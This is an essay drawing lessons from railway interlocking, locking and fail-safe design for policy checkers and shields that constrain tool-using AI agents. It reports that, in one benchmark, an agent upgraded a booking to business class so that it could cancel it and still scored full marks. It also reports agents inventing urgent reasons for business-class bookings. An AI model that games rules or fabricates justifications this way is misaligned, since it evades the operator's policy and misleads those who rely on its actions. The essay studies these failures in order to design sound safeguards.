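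The planner can also write a whole program before it reads any outside data. The program can contain loops and conditions, and can call a model that has no tools to interpret text. This allows much more complicated work than a list of steps, and a person or another program can inspect the program before it runs. The agent can make only the calls written in the program. However, a program that loops over an inbox may make hundreds of calls whose inputs come from strangers.

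### Working out the safe actions in each state

A shield recalculates the permitted actions in every state. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) wanted to leave such software unrestricted unless it was about to endanger safety. *Follow the STARs* (2025) similarly defines a shield as a check that intervenes only when the system would otherwise certainly break its specification.

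The shield has to look ahead. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. Forbidding the car to cross the edge is useless if it is already going too fast to stop, so the shield must make it brake much earlier. To work out when, the designer starts with all the safe states and removes any state in which every available action could lead, depending on what the surroundings do, to an unsafe state or one already removed. The designer repeats this until no more states drop out. Call the remaining set *W*. In each state *s* in *W*, the shield permits

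*D*(*s*) = {*a* ∈ *A* : every possible result of *a* in *s* lies in *W*}

where *A* is the set of all actions. The three-lever frame is a very simple shield. Its set *W* contains the four permitted settings, and *D* lists the levers that are free to move in each. When both signals are at stop, two levers are free. When one signal is clear, only its own lever is free, and moving it returns the signal to stop.

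*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares three ways to enforce the list. Action masking removes the unsafe actions before the software chooses. Action replacement lets it choose, then swaps an unsafe choice for a safe one. Action projection changes an unsafe choice to a nearby safe one, which makes sense for a steering angle but hardly for a tool call. Replacement performed best in the paper's benchmarks, though none involved language-model agents.

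In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a shield for language-model agents that follow written procedures. In their example, a company's travel manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking anything. The manual forbids flights under 500 kilometres, and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. At first, the agent may not book a flight from Toronto to Chicago. Once the distance check returns 700 kilometres, it may book an economy seat, but still not business class.

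If the developer can intervene while the model is writing, this shield masks the text fragments that would form an unsafe call, so the model can't write it. Otherwise, the shield blocks the finished call and suggests a permitted one. Unlike an ordinary checker, it also pushes the agent to complete the task by not letting it declare the job finished before the booking has gone through.

Shields leave the agent more freedom than a fixed plan, but they take more work to design because the designer has to describe how the agent's surroundings can change. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) reduces an agent's whole history to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it can write files and whether it has already done something irreversible. Ten such facts give 1,024 possible states, just as ten two-position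 levers would. The list has to include every fact that matters, because the shield cannot distinguish between situations that match on every listed fact.

That design also assumes that the agent can always halt safely. This is usually true of an agent that cancels reservations, but not of one that drives a car. Pandya, Bland and colleagues point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusing to steer as an obstacle approaches can itself cause an accident. Their guardrail therefore replaces a dangerous action with a safer one, using a learned estimate to choose it instead of a table that somebody has checked.

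### How tables go wrong

The most common danger is a missing condition. He and his colleagues had a language model draft their rules and checked the drafts by hand, but they still had to correct some rules and add others while auditing their results. One rule still seems to lack a condition. A plan they print lets insured passengers cancel only for reasons of health or weather, but the corresponding rule in their published list requires only that the passenger have insurance, so an insured passenger could cancel after a simple change of mind. They may have left out the reason for cancelling because no record could confirm it.

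A condition can also be too easy for the agent to satisfy. In a test without enforcement, a passenger asked to cancel two reservations. The airline allows passengers to cancel business-class bookings, so the agent upgraded one reservation to business class and then cancelled it. The agent received full marks on the benchmark task. He and colleagues call this an unintended workaround and note that their monitor would have stopped the cancellation, because the agent never checked whether any of the flights had already been flown.

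But neither of their two cancellation rules requires business class to have been the original cabin. An agent that upgraded the booking, looked it up again and then made the missing check would satisfy both. To prevent this, the rule would have to use the cabin from a lookup made before the agent changed anything. Railways mostly avoid the problem because a track circuit detects whether the line is clear, and the signaller's wish to send a train doesn't affect the result.

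Anand and colleagues saw a similar trick in travel booking, where agents often invented an urgent reason to book business class. Their shield accepts an urgent reason only if the record supports it. However, a language model decides what the record shows by interpreting the request and the tools' replies, so this condition is less dependable than one based on a distance in kilometres.

A rule can name the right tool and still permit the wrong inputs. One of Soteria's email rules requires the recipient's address to contain an "@", which catches typing mistakes but permits any email address. Another rule requires the amount of a refund to come from the reservation. The monitor checks this by tracing which data went into the figure, so a refund calculated as twice the fare would pass. The airline's compensation rule is much tighter because it sets the amounts at $100 per passenger for a cancelled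 flight and $50 for a delayed one. Tests can have the same weakness. Anand and colleagues found that SOP-Bench, a benchmark for following written procedures, accepted some incorrect runs because it did not check the relevant inputs.

Leaving out an input can also make a rule too strict. If the travel shield did not record which cities a distance check was for, one short trip would rule out flights everywhere. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a loose definition of safety may leave a self-driving car with no provably safe action at a junction except standing still.

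Translating a written policy into exact rules is hard even for experts. Anand and colleagues have one language model translate the policy and another write test cases. Ordinary software then reports where the rules and the tests disagree. Agreement is some evidence that the rules are right, but as they acknowledge, it does not prove that the rules cover every requirement. Both models might overlook the same clause. People also have to understand the rules, and Railway Signalling Concepts says that safety depends on readable control tables and competent people to interpret them.

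If one entry is general enough, it can permit actions that the rest of the table leaves out. One of Soteria's sets of tasks gives the agent a terminal (a general command line), and a rule forbids the command "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking. A test for that exact text would miss "rm -r -f", which does the same thing, and the many other programs that can delete files, including any that the agent writes itself. Forbidding more commands does not fix this, because everything not on the list stays permitted. The developer would have to replace the terminal with narrower tools, such as one that lists a folder's contents and one that deletes a named file from the agent's own output folder.

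## Keeping conditions true until the action is finished

A control table lists the conditions that must be true when a signal clears. They must stay true until the train has passed over the points. On 20 May 1970 a signal at Audenshaw Junction, near Manchester, cleared for an electric train, which moved off and reached the junction at 15 to 20 mph. The Department of the Environment (1971) reported that the points then moved under the train and derailed it.

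Points can also change in front of a train if a signaller cancels its route when the train is too close to stop. Railways use separate locks for the two dangers.

### Holding the points under a train

The oldest of these locks is the facing point lock, a bolt that passes through a bar joining the two movable rails and keeps them from shifting. The signaller can clear the signal only with the bolt in place. But once he had put the signal back to danger, he could withdraw the bolt, even if the train had passed the signal. Engineers therefore laid a locking bar along the rail just before the points. This locking bar has to rise before the bolt can come out, and the wheels of a train above it hold it down.

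A locking bar doesn't hold the points until the train reaches it. At Hull Paragon station in 1927, a signaller broke the rules by returning a signal to danger while a train was still passing it. This freed the points for about 1.9 seconds before the train reached the locking bar, and a colleague pulled the wrong lever in that time. The train collided head-on with another, and 12 passengers died. When the railway later resignalled the station, it removed about 100 locking bars, according to the trade journal Railway Signaling.

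Route locking does the same job with track circuits. Once the train has passed the signal, the interlocking keeps the points ahead locked until the train has gone over them. The simplest version keeps the entire route locked until the whole train has left it. Sectional release frees each part of the route as the last vehicle clears it. If a route crosses three sets of points, the signaller can move the first set for another train while the second and third are still locked.

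Even this left a short gap at Connington, on the main line north from London, in 1967. Railway Gazette's *Derailment at Connington* (1969) attributed the derailment of an express at about 75 mph to deliberate irregular actions by the signaller. The official inquiry concluded that in under two seconds he put the signal back to danger just as the locomotive reached it, withdrew the mechanical lock and lifted the catch of the points lever. He finished just before the train reached the track circuit that would have locked the lever electrically. He then moved the points under the train, and five people died. The Ministry of Transport described the frame's mechanical interlocking as conventional.

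### Holding the route in front of a train

Approach locking closes this gap. After the signaller returns a signal to danger, the route beyond it stays locked until the equipment detects that no train is approaching, or until a timer has run long enough for any train to have stopped or passed the signal. The US definition, *Locking, approach* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also requires it to prevent signals for conflicting routes from clearing. At Hull and Connington, such a timer would have kept the points locked after the signal returned to danger.

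The Department of the Environment's report on an accident at Lenton in 1971 gives the delay at Trent signal box as two minutes. *Quick Release of Approach Locking* (Greaves, 2005), a design proposal for Sydney's railways, gives the same figure.

Some numbers from Dutton's 1950 article, *Approach Distances And Times*, illustrate what two minutes covers. Dutton allows 15 seconds for the driver to notice that the signal has changed. The train then slows evenly, so its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. A train at 30 feet per second (about 20 mph) that needs 1,000 feet to stop will average 15 feet per second and take 67 seconds, or 82 seconds including the driver's 15.

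Suppose a signaller has cleared a branch signal and then cancels the route to let a main-line express go first. A branch train is approaching at 30 feet per second. The result depends on how far away it is:

| Seconds after cancelling | Train 1,500 feet from the signal | Train 600 feet from the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signal goes to danger, route stays locked | Signal goes to danger, route stays locked |
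| 15 | Driver brakes, 1,050 feet from the signal | Driver brakes, 150 feet from the signal |
| About 20 | Still slowing | Passes the signal at danger, and route locking takes over |
| 82 | Stops 50 feet short of the signal | Stops 850 feet beyond the signal |
| 120 | Timer ends and the points are free to move | Timer ends, but route locking holds any points the train has not cleared |

Without the delay, the signaller could have moved the points after ten seconds and cleared the main line for the express. The nearer train would then have run past its signal and into the express's path. The farther train was never a danger, but the express still had to wait the full 120 seconds, including 38 after the branch train had stopped. With no train on the approach, the signaller could have changed the route at once. Dutton notes that a railway that can tolerate the delays can also omit approach detection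 and run the timer after every cancellation.

By Dutton's method, the release time sometimes needs to be longer than two minutes. It is 315 seconds in another of his examples, where a slow train has already passed a clear warning signal 8,000 feet before the main signal, and its driver can't see the main signal until the train is 1,000 feet away.

Operators of busy railways want shorter delays. RSSB's *Approach Locking* (1979), a British standard, made release times depend on the spacing of signals, and RSSB's 1988 version shortened those times for major stations and critical junctions. In Sydney, where some signals were only 50 metres apart, the timer could also delay trains when nobody had cancelled anything, because a second train close behind the first could keep the signal approach-locked after the first had passed.

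Greaves proposed releasing the lock early if two track circuits beyond the signal changed in the order that a passing train would produce. A fault might produce the same changes and release the lock falsely. Greaves compared three versions of the logic, assuming that a fault affected both circuits at random, and estimated the relative chance of a false release as 1 in 32 for the loosest and 1 in 256 for the strictest. Greaves recommended the strictest, although there were too few records of track circuit failures to calculate the real probabilities.

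### When an agent's check goes out of date

Software has the same problem whenever it checks something and acts on it later. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The airline rule in the previous section requires a check that the passenger has flown none of the flights, but it doesn't limit how old the check may be. If the passenger boards after the check, the agent can still cancel the reservation without breaking the rule.

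Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, define the fault for agents that operate web pages. Call the state of the page *s*<sub>c</sub> when the agent looks at it and *s*<sub>u</sub> when the agent acts. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the button or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The fault occurs if

*s*<sub>c</sub> ≠ *s*<sub>u</sub> and Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>c</sub>) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*<sub>u</sub>)

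So a change elsewhere on the page is harmless. The fault needs a change in what the action refers to.

Jiang and colleagues ran ten open-source agents on nine pages they built to change on a schedule, and on five real websites. On one page, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less. It saw a price of $500, which rose to $700 while the model was choosing its next step. All ten agents acted on outdated values like this one, and all were too slow to use one-time passwords before they expired. Their results differed only when the layout changed, for instance when a subscription box appeared over a link. Three agents that selected page elements directly, instead of clicking at a position on the screen, avoided the wrong target.

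Their remedy monitors the page while the model plans and, immediately before the action, checks whether any changes were recorded. If so, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times and counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The remedy reduced failures from all 14 cases to none, while a written warning to the model about changing pages made no difference. The exposed interval shrank from roughly ten seconds to 0.13 seconds.

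That result measures safety, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how many tasks the protected agent still completed. They expect the agent to pause unnecessarily on pages where advertisements keep refreshing.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked at agents that call tools, using 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two calls. Reading through the correct sequence of calls for each task, they found 56 in which a later call assumed that something read earlier had not changed. This counts opportunities for a fault, since nobody actually changed anything between the calls. They tried three remedies:

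- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of exposed plans from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of tools. It caught 25% of the exposed sequences among the correct ones, and only 14% among those the agent planned itself.
- Combining two tools into one cut the average gap between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

Combining tools works because the model no longer stops to read the first result, so it suits only cases where ordinary code can decide what to do with that result. With all three remedies, the share of runs with a fault fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% probably includes only faults the monitor detected, because Lilienthal and Hong had found far more by hand.

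There is little other evidence. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 review, lists only these two papers on the subject.

### Two agents working on one resource

With several agents, the change may come from another agent doing its own job correctly. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a case on a live cluster, a set of computing services managed together. A faulty update had put the wrong software version on three services. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service, while agent B had to make a trial copy of one of them.

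A listed the services and found the three. At 4.5 seconds, B read the version of the service it was to copy, which was still faulty, and at 6.1 seconds it created the copy. At 8.2 seconds, A repaired the three services on its list, which did not include the new copy. Both agents reported success, and the faulty copy was ready to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have had the right version. The common precaution of giving each agent its own things to change would not have helped, because A and B never changed the same service.

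Database engineers require concurrent work to be "serialisable", meaning that the result must match what some one-at-a-time order would have produced. Lyu and colleagues tested ways of achieving this on ten pairs of tasks that they had chosen to conflict, with ten trials of each:

| Method | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5× | Correct in 13% of trials |
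| Locks | 1.04× | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Abort and retry | 0.93× | 0.95 aborts per trial, with model costs 1.83 times as high |
| Notify and repair | 1.4× | Within 5% of one-at-a-time correctness, with model costs 1.15 times as high |

Locks made the work much more reliable but saved almost no time. A railway route locks a few known sets of points, whereas agents tend to read widely before they start, and this scheme locks everything they read until the task ends. On the cluster, each agent soon held a lock on something the other needed to change, so neither could continue. The software discarded B's work and made B start again, and the pair took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when they ran one after the other. Sectional release is hard to copy here because a train no longer needs the points behind it, while an agent may still rely on anything it has read.

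Abort and retry lets both agents run and discards one agent's work if they conflict. Notify and repair sends the second agent a notice of what has changed and lets its model decide whether the change matters, whereas a railway interlocking never lets the signaller decide whether a conflict matters. On the cluster, B corrected its copy in 6.4 seconds, and both agents finished in 32.8 seconds. But across all the tests, the model misjudged the notice in five trials out of 100.

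Another approach treats the whole task as a transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) lets a task take effect only if its conditions hold at the end. If a step fails, *SagaLLM* (2025) undoes the earlier steps in reverse order, as a traveller might cancel a hotel and then the flight booked before it.

Some steps can't be undone. *Atomix* (2026) points out that restoring an agent's memory does not bring back an email it has sent. Lyu and colleagues hold back emails and payments until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished. This resembles approach locking because the irreversible step must wait until the conflicting work has finished.

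### People and services outside the lock

A railway lock works because the interlocking controls every set of points in the route. The guarantee from Lyu and colleagues similarly depends on every change to shared data passing through their software. An engineer who edits a service by hand bypasses that software, and so does a shop that raises a price. An agent using a browser has no general way to freeze a page while deciding what to do.

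Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers could accept an action together with a condition, and carry out the action only if the condition still held. A ticket seller could similarly accept an order to buy at $600 or less. Because the seller's system controls the price, it can check the price and complete the sale in a single step. If a service offers nothing like this, rechecking the condition just before the call leaves less time for it to change, but can't rule out a change.

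Waiting also has the opposite effect for an agent. In the railway example, a two-minute delay removes the danger because the branch train has by then either stopped or come under route locking. When an agent waits two minutes before acting, its check is two minutes old, and the seat it found may be gone unless the airline agreed to hold it.

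## Deciding what happens when a part fails

Every lock, timer and checker will eventually break, but designers can often choose what it does when it breaks. A signal with a flat battery may show either "stop" or "clear", and the American engineer William Robinson built one system of each kind, two years apart.

### Robinson's two circuits

Robinson installed his first automatic signals at Kinzua, Pennsylvania, in 1870. When a train entered a section of track, its wheels pressed a lever that closed an electric circuit and set the signal to danger. A second lever at the far end opened the circuit and returned the signal to clear. The railroad was satisfied, but Robinson looked for weaknesses. His account, reprinted in the American Railway Association's *The Invention of the Track Circuit* (1922), lists the situations in which this system would show a clear signal for an occupied track.

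They all arose because the circuit was normally open, meaning that no current flowed while the line was clear. The signal went to danger only if a train pressed the right lever and the wires and battery worked.

In the closed circuit, which Robinson patented in 1872, current flows whenever the line is clear. A battery at one end of an insulated section sends current along one rail, through a relay at the other end, and back along the other rail. The current holds the relay closed, which keeps the signal at clear. When a train enters, its wheels and axles join the two rails and give the current an easier path. The relay loses its current and opens, and a counterweight throws the signal to danger. A broken wire or a flat battery also cuts off the relay's current, so the signal goes to danger in those cases too.

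| Event | Open circuit (1870) | Closed circuit (1872) |
|---|---|---|
| A train enters at the usual end | Stop | Stop |
| The train breaks in two and only the front part leaves | Clear | Stop |
| A train enters from a siding or the far end | Clear | Stop |
| A wire breaks or the battery goes flat, then a train enters | Clear | Stop |

When Robinson demonstrated the system to the Emperor of Brazil near Boston in 1876, tearing up a rail sent the signal to danger almost at once.

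The closed circuit protects against a loss of current, but some faults supply current that should not be there. Robinson therefore promised too much in an 1874 circular when he said that any error would be "in behalf of safety". The American Railway Association's book lists stray current, defective relays and poor contact between wheels and rails as possible causes of a false clear signal. Cold weather adds to the risk. A typical relay that opened when the voltage fell to 0.1 volts at 70°F would stay closed until 0.085 volts at 0°F, so a train that made poor contact with the rails was less likely to open it.

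Maintenance staff could also weaken the protection. On track with wet or dirty ballast, current leaked between the rails and signals went to danger with no train present. Staff commonly responded by adding batteries. This got trains moving, but the extra current could hold the relay closed when a train was on the track. According to the book, the practice caused many false clear signals.

### Right-side and wrong-side failures

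Railways classify failures by their effect on protection. A right-side failure does not reduce the protection the signalling normally provides, according to *Right side failure* (2023), a glossary entry from the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA). An example is a signal stuck at danger because of a flat battery. Network Rail, which owns Britain's main-line tracks and signals, defines a wrong-side failure as one that could lead to an accident because the equipment did not fail safe. ERA's *Protected wrong side failure* (2023) classes such a failure as "protected" if another part of the signalling still gives acceptable protection.

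At Clapham Junction in 1988, a loose wire left over from rewiring touched other circuitry and made a signal show clear when it should have shown danger. The resulting collision killed 35 people. At London Waterloo in 2017, engineers left temporary test wiring in place, so the interlocking no longer controlled a set of points. The points diverted a passenger train into a stationary engineering train at low speed. *Summary of learning* (2023), from Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), counts six investigations into incidents where people had misapplied the design or testing rules introduced after Clapham.

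Network Rail recorded 2,936 signal failures in 2023–24, according to a government answer published by Parallel Parliament. The answer does not separate wrong-side failures from the rest.

The same fault can be right-side in one place and wrong-side in another. If a railway signal loses power, trains should stop, but if the warning lights at a level crossing lose power, a motorist sees no warning and may drive across. The Australian track operator ARTC therefore counts a total failure of crossing lights or barriers as wrong-side.

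Right-side failures also do harm if they are common. RSSB's *Train operations* describes a cluster of reports in 2023/24 about faulty magnets that set off warnings in drivers' cabs. The faults were officially right-side, but some lasted for months, and the people reporting them feared that drivers were getting used to false warnings.

### A safe restart that removed protection

The Cambrian lines in Wales have no lineside signals. Since 2011 a computer called the radio block centre has sent each train its permission to proceed and its speed limit, which equipment on the train enforces. Just after 11 pm on 19 October 2017, a train at Machynlleth requested a piece of track that it had already released and that the system had allocated to another train. The radio block centre restarted itself, as designed for such a conflict. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast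 line* (2019) calls this a safe response, because no train received permission to move during the restart.

The restart also erased all seven temporary speed restrictions. Unlike permanent speed limits, the radio block centre kept these in memory that does not survive a restart. GEST, the system signallers used to enter the temporary restrictions, was supposed to reload them, but failed because one part of its program, the "Operation thread", had stopped. A corrupted database was probably the cause, but RAIB could not confirm this because staff deleted the database and overwrote the logs while restoring the service.

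The designers had added a manual check to back up the reload. The railway needed safety integrity level 4, the highest of four, which for this system meant less than one dangerous failure in a billion hours. GEST was built only to level 2. To make up the difference, signallers had to compare the restrictions on GEST's screen with a printed list before they pressed a button to let trains run again.

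But the Operation thread also supplied the information for that screen. After the thread stopped, the screen went on showing the restrictions from before the restart, each with a green flag confirming it was in force. The program also enabled the button, which should have stayed blocked. The signallers saw what they expected and restored normal working.

GEST exchanged messages every half second with the radio block centre and with the signallers' screen, and an alarm would have gone off if either link had failed. Both links kept working, and no alarm monitored the thread between them. An error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally worked.

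The next morning, three drivers passed through the affected area without reporting anything. The fourth train ran at about 80 km/h through a 30 km/h restriction meant to give people at a level crossing time to see trains coming. Its driver reported the fault, and nobody was hurt.

This was much like Robinson's open circuit. A train that received no temporary restrictions ran as if none existed, just as his first signal showed clear when no current arrived. Software also lacks the physical tendency that made the closed circuit work. When a wire breaks, the current stops and gravity moves the signal. When a program stops, its last output may stay on display, even if that is a screen full of green flags. Its designers have to anticipate each way it could stop and provide a safe response, so a claim that software is fail-safe depends on whether they anticipated them all.

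The supplier (Ansaldo STS), Network Rail and the independent assessor who reviewed the documents all missed this failure. RAIB found that either separate data paths for the reload and the display or an alarm on the Operation thread would have prevented the incident. A related system on a French high-speed line avoided the problem because signallers there had no GEST screen on which to check a reload, so engineers moved the temporary restrictions into permanent memory.

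Since May 2022, the Cambrian system has used permanent memory too, according to a letter from the rail regulator, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024). Tests showed that the new version had eliminated this failure. But Stewart says that conventional testing cannot fully guarantee software, so the case for its safety rests on compliance with development standards. The original project was supposed to follow earlier versions of those standards, but RAIB found that it had departed from them. The simpler design is the stronger reason for confidence, because it no longer needs a reload or a signaller's check to preserve the restrictions.

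### When the policy checker breaks

An agent's policy checker that denies calls by default works somewhat like a closed circuit. If someone accidentally deletes the rule that permits a call, the checker refuses the call. A checker that works from a list of prohibitions behaves like the open circuit, because deleting the rule that prohibits a call lets that call through.

Suppose staff tell a shop's returns agent not to refund order 4471 while they investigate possible fraud. If the checker stores this as a temporary prohibition and loses it in a restart, the agent can make the refund. If the rule instead permits refunds only for orders with a current record marked "cleared", losing the record blocks the refund.

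The developer must also decide what happens if the checker itself crashes, fails to respond or cannot load its rules. The surrounding program can "fail open" and run the tool anyway, or "fail closed" and refuse. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a checker whose rules a language model translates from written instructions. This checker fails closed, blocking the agent's actions if it hits an error, which puts safety ahead of availability.

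A checker can fail closed without using default deny. The rules that Mondl and colleagues tested on medical-record tasks include one named "default_allow", which apparently permits any call that no other rule forbids. A checker with such a rule would refuse every call after a crash, but while running it would allow a dangerous call if the rule forbidding it were missing.

The Cambrian failure suggests two further precautions. First, the program should never reuse an old approval when the checker doesn't respond, because the approval may be out of date, like a green flag left on a screen. Each approval should cover one call and expire quickly. Second, a restarted checker should refuse every call until separate software has confirmed that all its rules have been restored, including the temporary ones.

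Frequent refusals create the same temptation as leaky track circuits did. Mondl and colleagues report from field testing that overly narrow policies make agents much less useful and that developers then switch the protection off entirely.

### When stopping does harm

Failing closed is safe only if stopping the agent is safe, which is usually true before a task begins and less often true halfway through.

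An agent paying a supplier may send the payment request and lose the connection before the reply arrives. If it stops, the bill may be unpaid, but if it tries again, it may pay twice. An agent moving a shop's customer records to a new database may stop halfway, leaving half the customers unable to log in.

Medical tasks can be worse, because stopping halfway may be dangerous whichever step comes first. Suppose an agent has to switch a patient from one blood thinner to another, either of which would be acceptable alone. If it cancels the first drug and then stops, the patient has no protection against clots. If it orders the second drug first and then stops, the patient could end up taking both and risk serious bleeding.

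Among the rules that Mondl and colleagues tested, one makes the agent stop after a tool error and another forbids it to retry a write to a record. They blocked 346 and 173 calls respectively when the researchers replayed recorded runs. Both are sensible precautions against an agent that continues after an error or orders a drug twice. But if the agent has already cancelled the first drug when the ordering tool returns an error, the same rules could block the order that the patient needs. The study measured how much of the written policy the rules enforced, but did not test whether interrupted tasks ended safely.

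Switching off doubtful railway equipment can also increase the danger. At Hockham Road level crossing in eastern England, Network Rail was not satisfied with the safety evidence for software that controlled red and green lights for road users, so it switched the system off while the supplier improved it. People then had to telephone the signaller for permission to cross. In 2016 a train hit a tractor there and seriously injured the crossing user. RAIB lists the switch-off as a factor in the collision.

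When a working checker refuses one call, the agent may still be able to finish the task another way, but a crashed checker blocks every call, including the one that would repair the damage. The developer therefore needs to ask, for each permitted action, what state the world would be in if no further call got through and how long that state could safely last.

### Getting out of a half-finished task

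The best protection is to arrange the work so that stopping halfway does little harm. The database agent can copy the records instead of moving them, and leave the old database in use until someone has checked the copy. If the agent stops before the shop switches to the copy, the shop carries on as before. For the patient, the hospital's software could offer a tool that replaces one prescription with the other in a single transaction. Neither design depends on anything working after the failure. But they require extra storage or new tools, and a copy goes out of date if customers keep placing orders while the agent works.

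A similar measure makes it safe to repeat a step. If every payment request has its own number and the bank supports ignoring numbers it has already processed, the agent can send the same request again without paying twice.

If a step can't be undone, a later action may compensate for it, as a refund offsets a payment. Compensation suits tasks that involve several companies, because no single system could undo everything at once. It is often incomplete, since the supplier may already have spent the money. The compensating action may also fail, and the checker has to permit it. If a developer lists "pay supplier" in the table but forgets "request refund", the agent can make a payment but can't ask for the money back.

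For tasks where even a short interruption is dangerous, the developer can write and test a recovery sequence beforehand. Ordinary software then runs it when the agent stops, without calling a model. The shields described earlier use the same idea by excluding any state from which the system could no longer reach safety. The sequence must not depend on the part that failed, so it needs its own small checker that permits only the calls in the sequence. The sequence should also be harmless if it runs unnecessarily, because an attacker who can crash the main checker can trigger it.

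The Cambrian staff had no such sequence for the failure they faced. They tried several restarts, and normal service resumed almost six hours after the driver's report. Soon afterwards, the control centre required staff to enter the restrictions by hand at every future restart and verify them with a test train. A later version of the instruction replaced this with a second restart and an independent check of the data log. A prepared sequence is quicker and easier to check than improvisation, but it covers only failures that somebody expected.

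A person can deal with unexpected failures. A pharmacist who learns that an agent stopped between two prescriptions can look at the patient, call the doctor and do something that no table lists. But people take time to respond, so the halfway state has to remain tolerable until someone arrives. They also need information that does not come from the failed part. RAIB found that the Cambrian signallers' check failed because they lacked such information, while the driver who noticed the fault was looking at a different screen.

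A useful handover would tell the person taking over which calls succeeded, which failed and which had an unknown result, using the records of the bank, hospital or database instead of the agent's summary. The software should save those records before anyone tries a repair. At Machynlleth, nobody had told staff which data to keep, and they erased the evidence that could have confirmed why the restrictions disappeared.

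## Checking the table and the mechanism that enforces it

A computerised interlocking can be wrong in its general rules, in the data for one site, or in its wiring, and railways check the three separately. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) describes this for Solid State Interlocking, the British system from the 1980s. Every site runs the same core program, and its makers argue its safety once for each type of hardware. Engineers then write a file for each site, setting out its routes and the conditions for each. They call this file data, but it reads like a program and is in effect an executable control table. Finally, installers wire the hardware to the signals and points. The faults at Clapham Junction and Waterloo were in the wiring, so no proof about the site file would have revealed them.

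For an AI agent, the policy checker corresponds to the core program, the rules for a particular job correspond to the site file, and the connections to real tools correspond to the wiring. Those connections must send every action to the checker and, as Palumbo and colleagues require, give it true facts.

People traditionally check site files by hand. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes how this is done in Belgium. The person who wrote the file tests that the interlocking responds properly to commands. An independent tester then tries every possible value of each condition, and the engineer in charge reviews the file. These checks find a missing condition fairly easily, but they are much worse at finding errors that appear only when several commands overlap, because there are too many combinations to try.

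### Proving a rule for every station

In *Towards the verification of a generic interlocking logic*, Cimatti, Griggio and Redondi (2024) tried to prove rules for all stations at once, as part of work for the Italian railways. In their simplified model, a station has any number of routes and track sections. A route can become active only if all its sections are free, and activating it locks them. They wanted to prove that two routes sharing a section are never active together.

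The natural method, as in Hoover's proof, is induction, which means starting from a safe state and showing that every permitted change keeps it safe. Here the second step fails at first. Suppose route A is active but one of its sections is marked free. Only one route is active, so the property holds. But because the section is marked free, route B, which also uses it, can become active and break the property.

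The station can never reach that state, because activating A locks its sections. But the induction has to include every state that satisfies the property, even those the station can't reach. Adding a second property, that no section of an active route is ever free, fixes the proof, because every permitted change preserves the two properties together. A separate program found the second property in under a second, though only for a model far simpler than a real interlocking.

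### SafeCap and the site file

SafeCap, the tool that Iliasov and colleagues built, uses the same kind of induction to check real site files. It doesn't try to prove that trains never collide, because that depends on much that the file does not control. Drivers sometimes misjudge their braking, and railways deliberately let trains couple together or share a platform. SafeCap instead checks 55 signalling principles derived from railway standards. Two of them are:

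- Whenever the interlocking orders points to move, it has confirmed that every track section over them is clear.
- Whenever the interlocking sets a route, it locks every part of that route.

The developers agree on each principle in structured English before they write the formula.

SafeCap breaks the site file into all the individual changes of state it can make, and tries to prove that each change preserves each principle. A typical file has about 10,000 possible changes, which gives roughly 550,000 small proofs. The same file may have something like 2<sup>2,000</sup> possible states, but the proofs never have to go through them one by one. Iliasov and colleagues give figures for three projects, which they ran on a 16-core computer:

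| Project | Routes | Sets of points | Possible changes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 64 | 29 | 4,462 | 3 seconds |
| X | 140 | 48 | 11,078 | 37 seconds |
| Z | 190 | 64 | 112,560 | 265 seconds |

Project Z had only about a third more routes than project X but ten times as many possible changes. The time depends more on the code's complexity than on the station's size.

By 2022 SafeCap had checked 26 British interlockings, 20 of them in live projects. Some findings were outright errors. Others were "vulnerabilities", where only something elsewhere in the file prevented a dangerous case, so a later edit might allow it. Some were deliberate exceptions, such as letting one train couple to another, and the rest were false alarms. An experienced signalling engineer had to decide which findings were which. SafeCap supplemented the manual checks but had not replaced any of them, and its developers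 were still gathering evidence that it could do so safely.

The proofs also assume that the equipment outside matches the plans. For instance, if a plan shows two sets of points always moving together, installers must have wired them to do so.

A failed proof can be hard to interpret. Tools that use satisfiability solvers, a common alternative, report a failure as a list of thousands or millions of true-or-false values, most of them irrelevant. *Why does it fail?* (Eriksson, 2026) describes a method that picks out the values most likely to matter and states them in railway terms, such as which route was in conflict.

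### Checking every state a station can reach

Busard and colleagues used model checking, in which software works out every state that a system can reach and tests each one. Their model combined the site file for Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes and seven sets of points, with two simulated trains. They wrote 139 properties, although their conclusion gives the number as 137. In words, the main ones are:

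- No train derails, and the fronts of two trains are never in the same place.
- Points never move while a train is on them or while a route has them locked.
- Conflicting routes are never set together.
- A signal clears only if every track circuit on its route is clear, and returns to danger as soon as a train starts along the route.
- The parts of a route unlock in the right order behind the train.

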